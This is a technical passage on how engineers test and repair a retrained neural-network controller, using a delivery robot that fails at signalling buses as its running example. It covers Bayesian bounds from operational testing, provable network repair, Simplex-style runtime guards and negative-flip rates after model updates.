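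Few engineers can defend a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference that asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. For a clean test aimed at showing a rate below *p*, where *p* is larger than ε, the resulting confidence is

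θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

In this worst case, acceptable robots barely meet the goal and all others are barely bad enough to reject, so the two kinds are as hard as possible to tell apart.

If the engineer is already 90% confident that retraining brought the rate down to 1 in 20,000 or better, by this formula she needs about 1,700 clean encounters to be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 2,000. If she starts out only 10% confident, she needs about 11,400. Zhao and colleagues find a similar spread for cars. The RAND method requires 275 million miles, while theirs requires 69 million with a strong prior belief and 476 million with a weak one.

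The shorter test is therefore only as sound as the reasons for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on simulations and on verifying simple safety subsystems that don't depend on machine learning. Retraining alone is a weak reason. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers defends counting such precautions because nobody would build a car without them, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the assessor's prior confidence.

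### Testing again after a failure

If a robot fails its test and the engineer retrains it, treating it as a new robot and repeating the same test can be too lenient. Littlewood and Wright (1997) show this in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, using the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to handle about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If it failed during the test, programmers would remove the fault and the software would face the same test again.

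Repeating the test in full after a fix ignores what the failure implies about the software's reliability. Littlewood and Wright start from a prior in which every failure probability is equally plausible, and count all demands before and after the fix. With one failure, the total must reach 6,635. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it came on the last demand of the first test, 2,033 more are enough. By the same rule, the robot that failed on its 2,000th encounter would need about 7,500 more encounters without a failure, rather than 6,000, to show a rate below 1 in 2,000.

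The rule does not assume that the repair lowered the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright defend this because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to that rate, and it may have been very little. They also acknowledge that their model assumes the true failure rate stays the same, so it does not account for a repair that introduces a worse fault. This omission is serious for a retrained network, whose weights may all have changed, so 7,500 is better read as a minimum than as a safe target.

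They also question whether a bound on the failure rate is the right thing to ask for, when a regulator mainly wants to know whether the system will get through its next stretch of work. Under the same prior, a system with *n* clean demands behind it gets through the next *m* without a failure with probability

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 6,000 encounters without a failure, the robot has about a 91% chance of getting through 600 more without one, but only about a 50% chance of getting through another 6,000. When the requirement is stated as the chance of getting through a set number of further encounters, a failure always makes the next test longer, even if it happened on the last encounter of the previous test.

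A company can respond by releasing the system in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) proposes limiting a new system's early operation enough to contain the risk, then using its safe record to justify expanding. Some of the 60,000 encounters then happen on real streets, where a remaining failure can hurt someone.

### What the old version's record is worth

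The old version's record is mainly a warning about the bus failure, but it may be the best evidence available about everything else the robot does. Suppose the old robot handled 100,000 pedestrian crossings without a failure. The retrained one might have handled only 500 by its release date. Even if none of those failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 167 on its failure rate.

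*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that testing supports a reliability claim about software only if it was done on the same version. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object to the common practice of reusing old evidence in full or throwing it away. They want the reliability calculation to reflect that assessors often have good but uncertain reasons to believe a change has made nothing worse.

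Even a small doubt turns out to be costly. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, take an old system with a known failure probability *p*_A and an assessor who is confident to degree *c* that the new one is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is

1 − (1 − *p*_A)*c*.

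If the robot's known failure rate was 1 in 100,000 and the assessor is 99% confident that retraining didn't make it worse, the chance of failure at the next crossing could still be as high as about 1 in 100. This is because the assessor's stated beliefs leave a 1% chance that the robot is worse, in which case it might fail at every crossing. A few crossings without a failure would rule out this extreme case, but not a robot that has become only somewhat worse.

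Even when the new system is certain to be better than the old one, Littlewood and colleagues warn that using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one gives optimistic results. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 demands, and the improvement reduced the failure rate in the second case to once in 200. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the expected failure rate is about 77 times as high with the improved figure as with the old one, because a system that fails once in 100 demands would almost certainly have failed by then, whereas one that fails once in 200 is more likely to have passed every test.

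Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a car needs after a change of version. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the company is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million, more than twice what A needed. B can need more miles than A, even with A's record behind it, because A started with a 90% prior confidence that it met a demanding safety goal, while B has only the 80% belief that it is no worse than A.

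In some of these calculations, more good driving by A eventually lowers confidence in B. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain why in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. The assessor allows that A might be excellent and B might be worse than A. As A's good record grows, the most likely explanation becomes that A is excellent, and under the worst-case prior, B is unacceptable whenever A is excellent.

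The effect disappears if the assessor can argue that B is probably no worse than A, whatever A's true failure rate is. The standard example is adding an independent safety monitor to the old system, because the new system fails only when the old one would have failed too. With enough failure-free operation of A, the assessor can be as confident in B before testing it as in that argument. An engineer who leaves the network alone and adds a written guard may be able to make this argument for the accidents the guard is meant to prevent. Retraining usually rules it out, because the new network may fail at crossings that the old one handled.

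Old evidence is worth much less than new even in the milder case where only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software fixed. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

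### Tests that do not resemble operation

The *p* in these formulas is the failure rate under the conditions of the test. Suppose the robot fails only in low sun, where it misses one signalling bus in 200. If one in ten real encounters happens in low sun, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If the test is run mostly around midday, and only one encounter in a hundred happens in low sun, the rate during the test is 1 in 20,000. An unrepaired robot would then get through 6,000 encounters without a failure about 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the test had the same share of low-sun encounters as real use.

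In the nuclear case, the operator and the regulator agreed that a simulator could produce demands with the same statistics as real ones. Engineers first listed types of event, such as a pipe break, and then assigned probabilities to details such as its size and location. This was feasible because the range of emergencies at a reactor is fairly limited. Listing the ways a bus can appear on a street is much harder, and a simulator that produces 60,000 encounters overnight can still leave out the kind that causes the failure.

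If the engineer suspects that low sun causes the failure, she can choose to test only in low sun. About 600 encounters without a failure are then enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200 in those conditions, a tenth of the number she would need with ordinary sampling. But if she is wrong about the cause, she may learn very little from these encounters.

### Using the same tests repeatedly

A test also loses value when the engineer keeps using it. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system repeatedly given a test of the same length will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs anything. Each unrepaired version of the robot has a 5% chance of passing a test of 6,000 new encounters. If the engineer retrains 14 times without removing the cause, the chance that at least one version passes is about 51%.

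She can allow for this by counting her attempts. If she expects to make up to ten, she can make each test long enough that an unrepaired robot would have only a 0.5% chance of passing, which takes about 10,600 clean encounters per attempt. This keeps the overall chance of accepting an unrepaired version at or below 5%, but only if she also counts the versions she tried and discarded.

Another problem with a stored regression suite is that its scenes never change. Each time a version fails a scene, she is likely to look at it, collect similar clips and retrain. After enough rounds, the suite has in effect become training data, even if none of its recordings entered the training set. A pass still shows that the known scenes work, the first of the three meanings of "fixed". But the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that the test scenes had no influence on the version under test, so she can't use the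 suite's size as *n*. To make a claim about new buses, she needs scenes that nobody used to build or choose the version, and once she has acted on the results, she needs new ones again.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing is slow because nearly every encounter is uneventful. *Accelerated testing* runs more of the situations where failure is more likely, then corrects for their extra share. In *importance sampling*, the engineer draws test situations from a distribution *Q* instead of the real distribution *P*, and gives each failure the weight *P*/*Q*. Suppose she runs 4,000 encounters, half of them in low sun, when only a tenth of real encounters are. An unrepaired robot would fail about ten times. Each failure has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.2/4,000, which is again 1 in 2,000. Ordinary sampling would have produced about two failures, too few for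 a good estimate.

The correction depends on knowing *P*. If low sun really accounts for a fifth of encounters, her estimate is half what it should be. *Q* must also include every kind of situation in which the robot can fail. One unexpected failure outside low sun would have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which would nearly double the estimate. A related technique, the *cross-entropy method*, moves *Q* in rounds towards the situations that came closest to failure. According to Salako and Muhammad, such approaches typically require complete priors, detailed records of failure types, or validated simulation models.

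*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a way to choose which situations to test, using a second model that estimates the probability that a controller will fail from a given starting situation. A finished controller fails too rarely to provide many examples, so the method can reuse data collected while the controller was still in training. In two experiments, the search found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing. The method relies on the finished controller failing in situations similar to those where it failed during training. Retraining may weaken that similarity, and the older data might not include a failure that retraining introduced.

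If a search finds even one confirmed failure at a signalling bus, the failure class is not gone, however many encounters the robot has handled correctly. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the engineer can't tell whether the failures are gone or the search missed them. She would need a mathematical proof to rule them out for every input in a stated set.

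## Proving a repair, and guarding the controller with written rules

To prove something about a neural network, the engineer first has to state it as numerical limits on the output for every input in a certain set. Suppose a small network sets the delivery robot's speed from two inputs, the distance to a bus and a score for how likely it is that the stop signal is showing. She might require a speed of zero whenever the distance is under 10 metres and the score is above 0.8. Infinitely many pairs of inputs meet those conditions, so she can't test them all, but she may be able to prove that the network obeys the rule for every one.

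### How a proof covers infinitely many inputs

Many of these proofs concern networks made of ReLUs, simple units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy network with a single input *x*. For *x* between 0 and 2, its output is

*y* = −ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1).

Suppose *y* must never rise above 0 in this range. One way to prove that it doesn't is to split the range wherever a ReLU switches on or off, because the graph is a straight line between those points. Here the second ReLU switches on at *x* = 1. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so it is enough to check *x* = 0, 1 and 2, where *y* is 0, −1 and −1.

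This becomes much harder as networks grow, because *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Exact solvers try to avoid checking them all. Katz and colleagues published an early one, Reluplex, in 2017. They tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each and advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A typical requirement is that the network never directs the aircraft towards an intruder within a certain distance.

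The alternative is to calculate with ranges instead of single values. For *x* between 0 and 2, the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2 and the second something between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between −2 and 1. The true range is −1 to 0. The calculated range is wider because it doesn't account for both ReLUs receiving the same *x*, and its upper limit of 1 is too high to prove the requirement. Splitting the range of *x* at 1 makes the proof work. In the lower half, the second ReLU always outputs zero, so *y* can't exceed 0. In the upper half, the first ReLU outputs at least 1 and the second at most 1, so *y* again can't exceed 0.

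A property proved with ranges holds, but a proof may fail only because the pieces were too large. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten slices per input, a network with two inputs needs 100 pieces and one with ten inputs needs ten billion.

### Repairing chosen points and regions

If the network does break the rule, the engineer has to change its weights. Finding a suitable change is harder than checking one, because a repair method has to decide whether any new set of weights would make the condition hold for all inputs, while a verifier only decides whether it holds for a given set. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies repair with a limit on how many weights may change, so that the rest of the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, still applies. If each weight can take only finitely many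 values, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, and the paper conjectures that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Existing tools adjust the weights continuously and then round them, so an engineer would have to verify the network again after rounding.

Sotoudeh and Thakur make the problem manageable by changing only one layer and modifying the network's design. In their toy network, the output at *x* = 0.5 is −0.5, and they want it between −1 and −0.8. At *x* = 1.5 it is −1, and they want it between −0.2 and 0. Editing the weights directly is awkward because each weight affects both a unit's output and the point where the unit switches on. Changing the second unit to ReLU(2*x* − 1), for example, makes its output steeper but also makes it switch on at 0.5 instead of 1. They therefore keep two copies of the network. The first stays frozen and is used only to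 determine which units are on. The second computes the output, and they edit its weights.

The switching points now stay where they were, so the output at any given input depends linearly on the changes within one layer. Let *a* be the change in the first unit's weight, and *b* and *c* the changes in the second unit's weight and constant. The new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5*a* at *x* = 0.5, and −1 − 1.5*a* + 1.5*b* + *c* at *x* = 1.5.

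Linear programming, a standard technique, then finds the changes with the smallest total that satisfy both requirements. These are *a* = 0.6, *b* ≈ 1.13 and *c* = 0, which give outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

This guarantee covers only two inputs. Just below *x* = 1, the repaired network outputs about −1.6, although the old network never went below −1 in this range. As *x* passes 1, the output jumps to about −0.47. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) reject the method for robots because it can make a network discontinuous. A jump like this in a steering command could itself be dangerous.

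For a finite list of inputs, the engineer could also retrain the network and then run it on every item. If it gets them all right, she knows as much about those inputs as she would after a provable repair. The solver's advantage is that it either finds the smallest change to the layer or proves that no change to that layer will work. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that when a retraining run fails, the engineer can't tell whether a different learning rate would have succeeded.

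Their second algorithm covers infinitely many inputs by repairing a whole polytope, a region with flat sides. It divides the region into pieces on which the network is linear, then repairs the corners of each piece. In one example, a network that reads handwritten digits drops from 96.5% accuracy to 20% on foggy images. The line between a clear image and its foggy version contains that image with every intermediate amount of fog, and the algorithm can guarantee the right answer along the whole line. But the guarantee doesn't extend to another digit, or to the same digit under a different pattern of fog. The algorithm also requires ReLUs or similar units, and finding the pieces is practical mainly for regions with one or two dimensions.

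REASSURE, a 2021 method by Fu and Li, keeps the original weights and adds a patch that corrects the output in the linear region containing a faulty input, meaning the set of nearby inputs over which the network is a single linear function. The guarantee covers every input in that region. The engineer doesn't choose the region's size, which depends on where the ReLUs switch.

### Repairing a powered ankle

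Majd and colleagues tested their method, NNRepLayer, on a controller for a prosthetic lower leg. They recorded a healthy person walking with motion sensors on the thigh, shin and foot, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs to predict the ankle angle from the movement of the upper and lower leg. They imposed three kinds of requirement. The first kept the ankle angle within fixed limits, and the second limited how quickly it could change. The third was an if-then rule of the kind a doctor might set to protect a patient's joints: when the thigh angle was between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle angle could not be between 1 and 3 degrees.

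NNRepLayer changes one layer. It minimises the error on the original training data together with the size of the weight change, because even a small change in weights can alter a network's behaviour considerably. The requirement is a hard constraint on each sample in a repair set, which here had 150 samples. The solver also has to decide whether each affected ReLU is on or off for every sample, which makes the calculation slow. Any solution it returns satisfies the requirement on all the samples in the repair set, but Majd and colleagues state that the guarantee covers no other input.

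They compared NNRepLayer with REASSURE, retraining from scratch and fine-tuning. For retraining and fine-tuning, people labelled the faulty samples with acceptable outputs, and training continued until the network handled every faulty sample in the repair set correctly. Each cell in the table shows the share of faulty samples repaired, followed by the share of test samples that went from safe to faulty, both averaged over 50 runs.

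| Requirement | NNRepLayer | Retraining | Fine-tuning | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle within limits | 99% / 0.09% | 98% / 0.65% | 97% / 0.95% | 97% / 0% |
| Limited rate of change | 98% / 0.19% | 98% / 0.28% | 88% / 2.47% | 19% / 85% |
| If-then rule | 93% / 0.11% | 76% / 0.12% | 72% / 0.27% | no solution |

Ordinary retraining repaired about the same share of faults as NNRepLayer on the first two requirements, but a much smaller share on the if-then rule. This is probably because the rule allows angles on both sides of a forbidden band, and a network trained to come close to its labels can output an angle inside the band. On that rule, NNRepLayer and retraining introduced almost the same share of new faults, and the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Fine-tuning took 8 to 25 seconds on average, far less than retraining or NNRepLayer, but it introduced the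 most new faults of the three methods.

The choice of layer also mattered. When Majd and colleagues tried to repair only the last layer, the solver found no solution for the rate limit or the if-then rule. They also tested the first two requirements on a real device. The same healthy person wore the prosthesis on an adapter and walked for ten minutes. The extra weight made the person's gait slower and less symmetrical than in the training data. The repaired controllers stayed within their limits, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one person on one walk.

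Repair time is a serious limitation. Repairing the 32-unit layers took about two to eight minutes on average. For a network with 256 units per layer and 1,000 samples, Majd and colleagues stopped the solver after 10 hours and used the best solution it had found, which repaired all the faulty samples. In a 64-unit network, changing only ten units cut the repair time from six hours to 30 minutes and gave a nearly equal result. However, they chose those units at random, and some choices had no solution.

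Running a verifier after each repair can extend the guarantee beyond the listed samples, as Majd, Clark and colleagues showed in *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023). The verifier looks for inputs that still break the rule, and the next repair includes them. If this loop ends, the guarantee covers every input in the region that the verifier searched. For the limit on the ankle angle, they checked boxes around the faulty samples. After one repair, the network was safe throughout boxes reaching 0.5 in each direction from every sample. When the boxes were twice as wide, it was safe throughout 88% of them after the second repair and 100% after the third. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because each repair can create new violations.

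### Larger networks

A network with 256 units per layer is large enough for some robots, but far smaller than the networks that process camera images. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but the ones it repairs classify short texts and don't control anything. Earlier provable methods for Transformers changed only the final layer, which in a two-class model has two rows of weights and can hold only a few corrections. WARP changes the layer before it, and keeps the calculation manageable by treating the effect of a small weight change as linear.

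The engineer supplies a list of texts to correct and a list whose answers must stay the same. WARP solves for a small change that satisfies both lists, then updates its linear estimate of the network and repeats. A final check on the real network confirms the result. Hsu and colleagues report that WARP corrected every text on the first list and preserved every answer on the second. On new adversarial texts, which attackers had altered slightly to cause mistakes, it did up to 18.8 percentage points better than methods based on ordinary training. Fine-tuning the whole layer also corrected every text on the first list, but it did worst on new attacks.

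WARP also guarantees a small safe zone around each corrected text, but the zone lies in the space of numbers that enter the repaired layer, and replacing a single word could move those numbers outside it. On some models, WARP also needs a short round of fine-tuning before the repair. The answers it preserves are those the model gives after that round, so anything the model forgot during fine-tuning doesn't count as a loss. An engineer who used such a method on a controller would therefore want to compare the final version with the one that was on the road.

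### Repairing where the machine ends up

These methods constrain a network's output for one input at a time. A robot can keep every command within its limits and still end up in the wrong place, so Lu and colleagues judge a repair by where the robot goes from each starting state. In their main example, a simulated underwater vehicle follows a pipe and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for 30 seconds. They divided the starting positions and headings into 2,000 small regions. A verifier proved that the original controller succeeds from every start in 141 of them. In 896 others, they found at least one failure among 100 sampled starts. The remaining 963 had no failures in the samples, but the verifier couldn't prove them safe.

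Their algorithm adds small random numbers to the weights and simulates the result. It keeps changes that help in a failing region, and sometimes keeps a slightly harmful one to avoid getting stuck. It rejects any change that causes a failure from a sampled start in a protected region. The proven regions are protected from the beginning, and repaired regions become protected as the search goes on. The verifier checks everything again at the end.

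All 141 proven regions remained proven, and 730 of the 896 failing regions no longer had a failure among their samples. The same random search without protection also repaired 730 regions, but 9 of the proven ones no longer passed the verifier. Following the gradient, as ordinary training does, repaired nothing because every step it tried broke a protected start. In a second example, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The protected search repaired 23.5% of the failing regions there and the unprotected search repaired 36.1%, but the unprotected search lost 29 of 366 proven regions.

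"Repaired" is a much weaker claim here than "proven". After the repair, the verifier could prove only 173 of the underwater vehicle's 2,000 regions. For another 1,661, the evidence is that 100 starts in each region succeeded. By the rule of three, even 100 fresh successes would allow about 3% of the starts in a region to fail. These starts weren't fresh, because the algorithm had also used them to choose the weights. The proofs also assume that the simulator's equations describe the vehicle correctly and that its sensors have negligible noise.

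A verifier's calculations can also guide ordinary training. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, simulate a rectangular robot that moves between two rooms through a corridor. They divide its possible positions and orientations into boxes and calculate, for each box, a larger box that contains everywhere the robot could be one step later. They add a penalty to the loss wherever that larger box overlaps a wall, then retrain. Over 50 rounds, the total volume of overlap fell by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9% for three controllers, but it didn't reach zero for any of them. All three also fitted the example routes slightly less well than before.

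Some of the remaining overlap may not correspond to real collisions, because the calculated boxes are larger than the true set of positions. But the overlap still shows the engineer where a collision is possible and puts an upper limit on the size of that region. She could keep the robot out of those places or use written code to monitor it there.

### A written guard around the network

A runtime guard is probably the closest thing to a source patch for a learned controller, because a colleague can review the guard's code, and the robot behaves as before whenever the guard doesn't intervene.

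The best-known design is Simplex, by Sha and colleagues. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but has no proof of safety, with a simple baseline controller that engineers have verified. A decision module monitors the advanced controller's commands and switches to the baseline if the next command would, within one time step, take the machine to a state from which the baseline could no longer guarantee safety.

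*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies this design to a simulated rover that drives to a target among fixed obstacles. The baseline's first action is to brake. From speed *v* with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is 0.2 metres at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared. The designers add a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a centimetre for gaps between the sensors. At top speed, the guard therefore intervenes if the network's next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of the nearest obstacle.

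Anyone who knows the braking distance can check this rule, and it holds for any command the network gives, including ones that no test has produced. Retraining the network does not change the argument for the guard. But the guard does not correct the network's mistakes. It prevents only the harm that its rule describes, so it would not help a rover that never reached its target.

One drawback is lower performance. In the original Simplex design, the baseline stays in control after a switch until someone re-enables the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the network once the rover has enough room. Their guard switched to the baseline in 456 of 10,000 runs, and in those runs the baseline drove for about 16 seconds on average. The baseline stops the rover, picks a safe direction at random and moves off, which is not a good way to reach a target.

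A guard also needs something safe to fall back on. In their second example, a network controls an insulin pump, and the fallback can only switch the pump off. It can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the guard has to predict a dangerous drop in blood sugar well before it happens. The obvious fallback for the delivery robot is to stop, but stopping in the middle of a junction may create a new danger.

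Phan and colleagues also used the guard to improve the network. They recorded each unsafe command the network proposed with a large penalty, and retrained the network while the baseline was driving. In 1,000 test runs without the guard, the original rover network gave an unsafe command in 100 runs, and the retrained one in 8. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The unsafe commands that remained are a reason to keep the guard after retraining.

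The way engineers use the guard's corrections in training can greatly affect how safe the network's own commands are. In a test with an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright, Phan and colleagues trained some networks on the baseline's safe commands in place of the networks' own unsafe ones. Those networks gave an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that were instead penalized for their unsafe commands gave none. An engineer who trains a network only on the guard's corrections may end up with one that depends completely on the guard.

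Every guarantee in this design assumes that the guard knows the state of the machine and its surroundings. The rover has 32 distance sensors, and the proof assumes that no obstacle extends more than a centimetre into the gap between two neighbouring beams. If a thin pole stood in such a gap, the rover could hit it even though the code worked as designed. Phan and colleagues note that when sensors don't show the full state, engineers can often reconstruct it from past measurements, but with errors.

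### Requirements that nobody can write down

A sceptic could object that these proofs work for ankle angles and braking distances because people can write such requirements as numbers. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a stopped bus with its signal on, which is why the robot needs a neural network to recognise one. Without such a definition, nobody can specify the set of inputs over which to prove that the robot always waits.

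The objection is right about camera images, but it doesn't apply to every cause of the failure. The robot may have detected the signal, stopped and then set off too soon. If one network scores the signal and a second turns the score into a speed, the engineer can state the second network's task in numbers and prove that it never moves the robot while the score is high. She could also write a guard that reads the same score and keeps the robot still while it is high. Either method would rule out this cause for every bus whose signal the first network detects. Neither would help if the robot missed the signal in low sun, because the score would be low and the rule would not apply.

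She can also replace the missing definition with examples, such as a recorded image of a signalling bus and the same image with strong glare added. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method for foggy digits could, in principle, guarantee the right answer for every amount of glare between the two, while replaying the images would test only those two. But each guarantee covers one image and one pattern of glare, and the next bus will produce a different image. Adding more lines or boxes covers more variations of the recorded scenes, but it still doesn't define a bus.

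A third reply is to let a trained model supply the requirement. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, did this for a simulated robot in a hospital. They used a model that predicts from distance readings whether the robot is about to collide, and adjusted the controller until the model predicted no collisions on the training data. In test runs, the share of safe samples rose from 74.4% to 97.8%, and the share of runs that reached the goal from 68.7% to 98.1%. Two reinforcement-learning methods given the same three hours of simulation were about as safe or slightly safer, but reached the goal in only 72% to 78% of runs.

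This approach gives up the proof, since the repair checks only samples and the requirement is only as accurate as the model it relies on. For the delivery robot, a second network could detect whether a scene contains a signalling bus. If the engineer trained it on the same clips as the first, it might miss the same buses, and a controller that always matched its output would still drive past them. A separate source of information, such as a radio message from the bus, would help more, because a guard could then act even when the camera network missed the bus. The engineer would still have to test how often the message failed to arrive.

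## Experiments on what a retrained model newly gets wrong

Provable repair doesn't yet work for networks as large as those that process camera images, so an engineer who retrains one has to test for new mistakes. The most direct way is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their results on each one.

Suppose she has 10,000 labelled test scenes. The old robot handles 9,000 of them correctly and the retrained one 9,200, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. When she compares the two scene by scene, she finds that retraining corrected 500 errors and introduced 300 new ones, which are the negative flips. She could not have learned this from the accuracy figures alone, because the same rise is compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 800.

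Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that change from right to wrong, here 300/10,000, or 3%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 300/9,000, or 3.3%. The two rates differ more when the old version was poor. If it had handled only 1,000 scenes correctly and the new one failed on 300 of those, the flips would make up 3% of all scenes but 30% of those the old version got right.

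### Retraining on the same data

Some cases change from right to wrong, or the reverse, even when the engineer adds no data. Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Both networks got about 30% of the test photographs wrong, but the second failed on 6.44% that the first had classified correctly, and corrected almost exactly as many. If the two networks had made their errors independently, about 21% of the photographs would have gone from right to wrong, so the networks shared most of their errors.

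Text classifiers behave similarly. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, fine-tuned the language model BERT for seven tasks. When they changed only the random seed, an average of 4.31% of test items flipped, ranging from 1.95% to 11.43% across tasks. The highest figure is imprecise because that task had only about 300 test items. On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy was 86.03% both before and after the seed change, yet 4.17% of items flipped.

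An engineer can use such a rerun as a baseline. If she retrains the robot from scratch with the new bus clips and 5% of her test scenes flip, the clips may have caused few of those flips. To find out, she would have to retrain once more without the clips and count the flips again.

### Updates that raise accuracy

Most updates are meant to improve the model. Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training photographs, and Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with a larger version. Schumann and colleagues added examples to the training data of three text classifiers, which is closest to what the engineer does with her clips. In the table, the share of cases corrected equals the gain in accuracy plus the share newly wrong.

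| Update | Accuracy | Cases corrected | Cases newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, twice the training data (Yan and colleagues) | 71.4% → 76.4% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Pairs of questions, larger network (Xie and colleagues) | 90.8% → 91.1% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Voice-assistant requests, more data (Schumann and colleagues) | 81.8% → 83.4% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Banking queries, more data (Schumann and colleagues) | 82.8% → 86.2% | 6.4% | 3.0% |
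| News articles, more data (Schumann and colleagues) | 85.0% → 88.0% | 6.4% | 3.4% |

In the voice assistant, retraining introduced about two errors for every three it corrected. Starting from the old version's weights reduced the flips in Schumann and colleagues' three classifiers to 2.8%, 1.6% and 2.4%, with about the same accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' test with twice the data, it reduced flips from 3.98% to 3.28%, but the new network's error rate was 1.3 percentage points higher than after training from scratch.

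Adding training data can make flips more common. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, studied active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks the next examples for people to label. In two image collections, accuracy rose as they added labelled images. The share of images that flipped from one round to the next fell in the collection with 10 categories but rose in the one with 100. It also rose when they made about half the categories scarce in the training data but common in the test data. They suggest that when a category has few examples, each new batch can considerably shift the network's decision boundaries. Signalling buses are similarly scarce in the robot's training data, appearing in only a tiny fraction of the frames.

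Benkert and colleagues also ran an idealised experiment in which they already knew every label. Choosing new training examples from the latest negative flips gave some of the highest accuracy, and led to fewer flips than choosing examples that both versions got wrong. This is a reason for the engineer to collect clips of whatever the last update broke, as well as clips of buses.

### Predicting which cases will flip

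An engineer who knew which cases an update was likely to break could check them by hand or leave them to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for a way to predict such cases in language models. They compared five pairs of successive releases from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose in every pair, but the new versions failed on between 2.6% and 55.2% of the problems that the old ones had solved, depending on the pair and the test.

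The 55.2% comes from a Mistral update tested on 5,000 mathematics problems. The new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, although it solved slightly more problems overall. Those 248 problems are only about 5% of the full set.

Flips were often cases the old version had only just got right, though this varied by task. Sheng and Lu compared the old model's confidence in answers that flipped and answers that stayed right. On the larger set of multiple-choice questions, the flipped answer had the lower confidence in 74% to 84% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. On one set of programming tasks, the figure was only 44% to 64%. In Yan and colleagues' image tests, the flipped photographs also tended to be uncertain ones, but many equally uncertain photographs did not flip.

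The new model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two versions as well often helped, for example by measuring how much more probable the new model's answer was under the new model than under the old one. No signal worked best for every task or update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. These results depend on knowing which of the old model's answers were right. Without that knowledge, the accuracy of the ranking by new-model confidence fell from 82–85% to 59–63% on the larger multiple-choice set.

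Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In a mathematics test with one Qwen update, this caught 40% of the flips. But those requests also lost any improvement from the new model. Overall accuracy clearly rose in only one of three trials, by 1.8 percentage points, or about three programming tasks out of 164. They had also chosen the signals after seeing the results. The newest model they tested dates from April 2025, and none of the models used a separate reasoning phase, so flip rates may differ for current systems.

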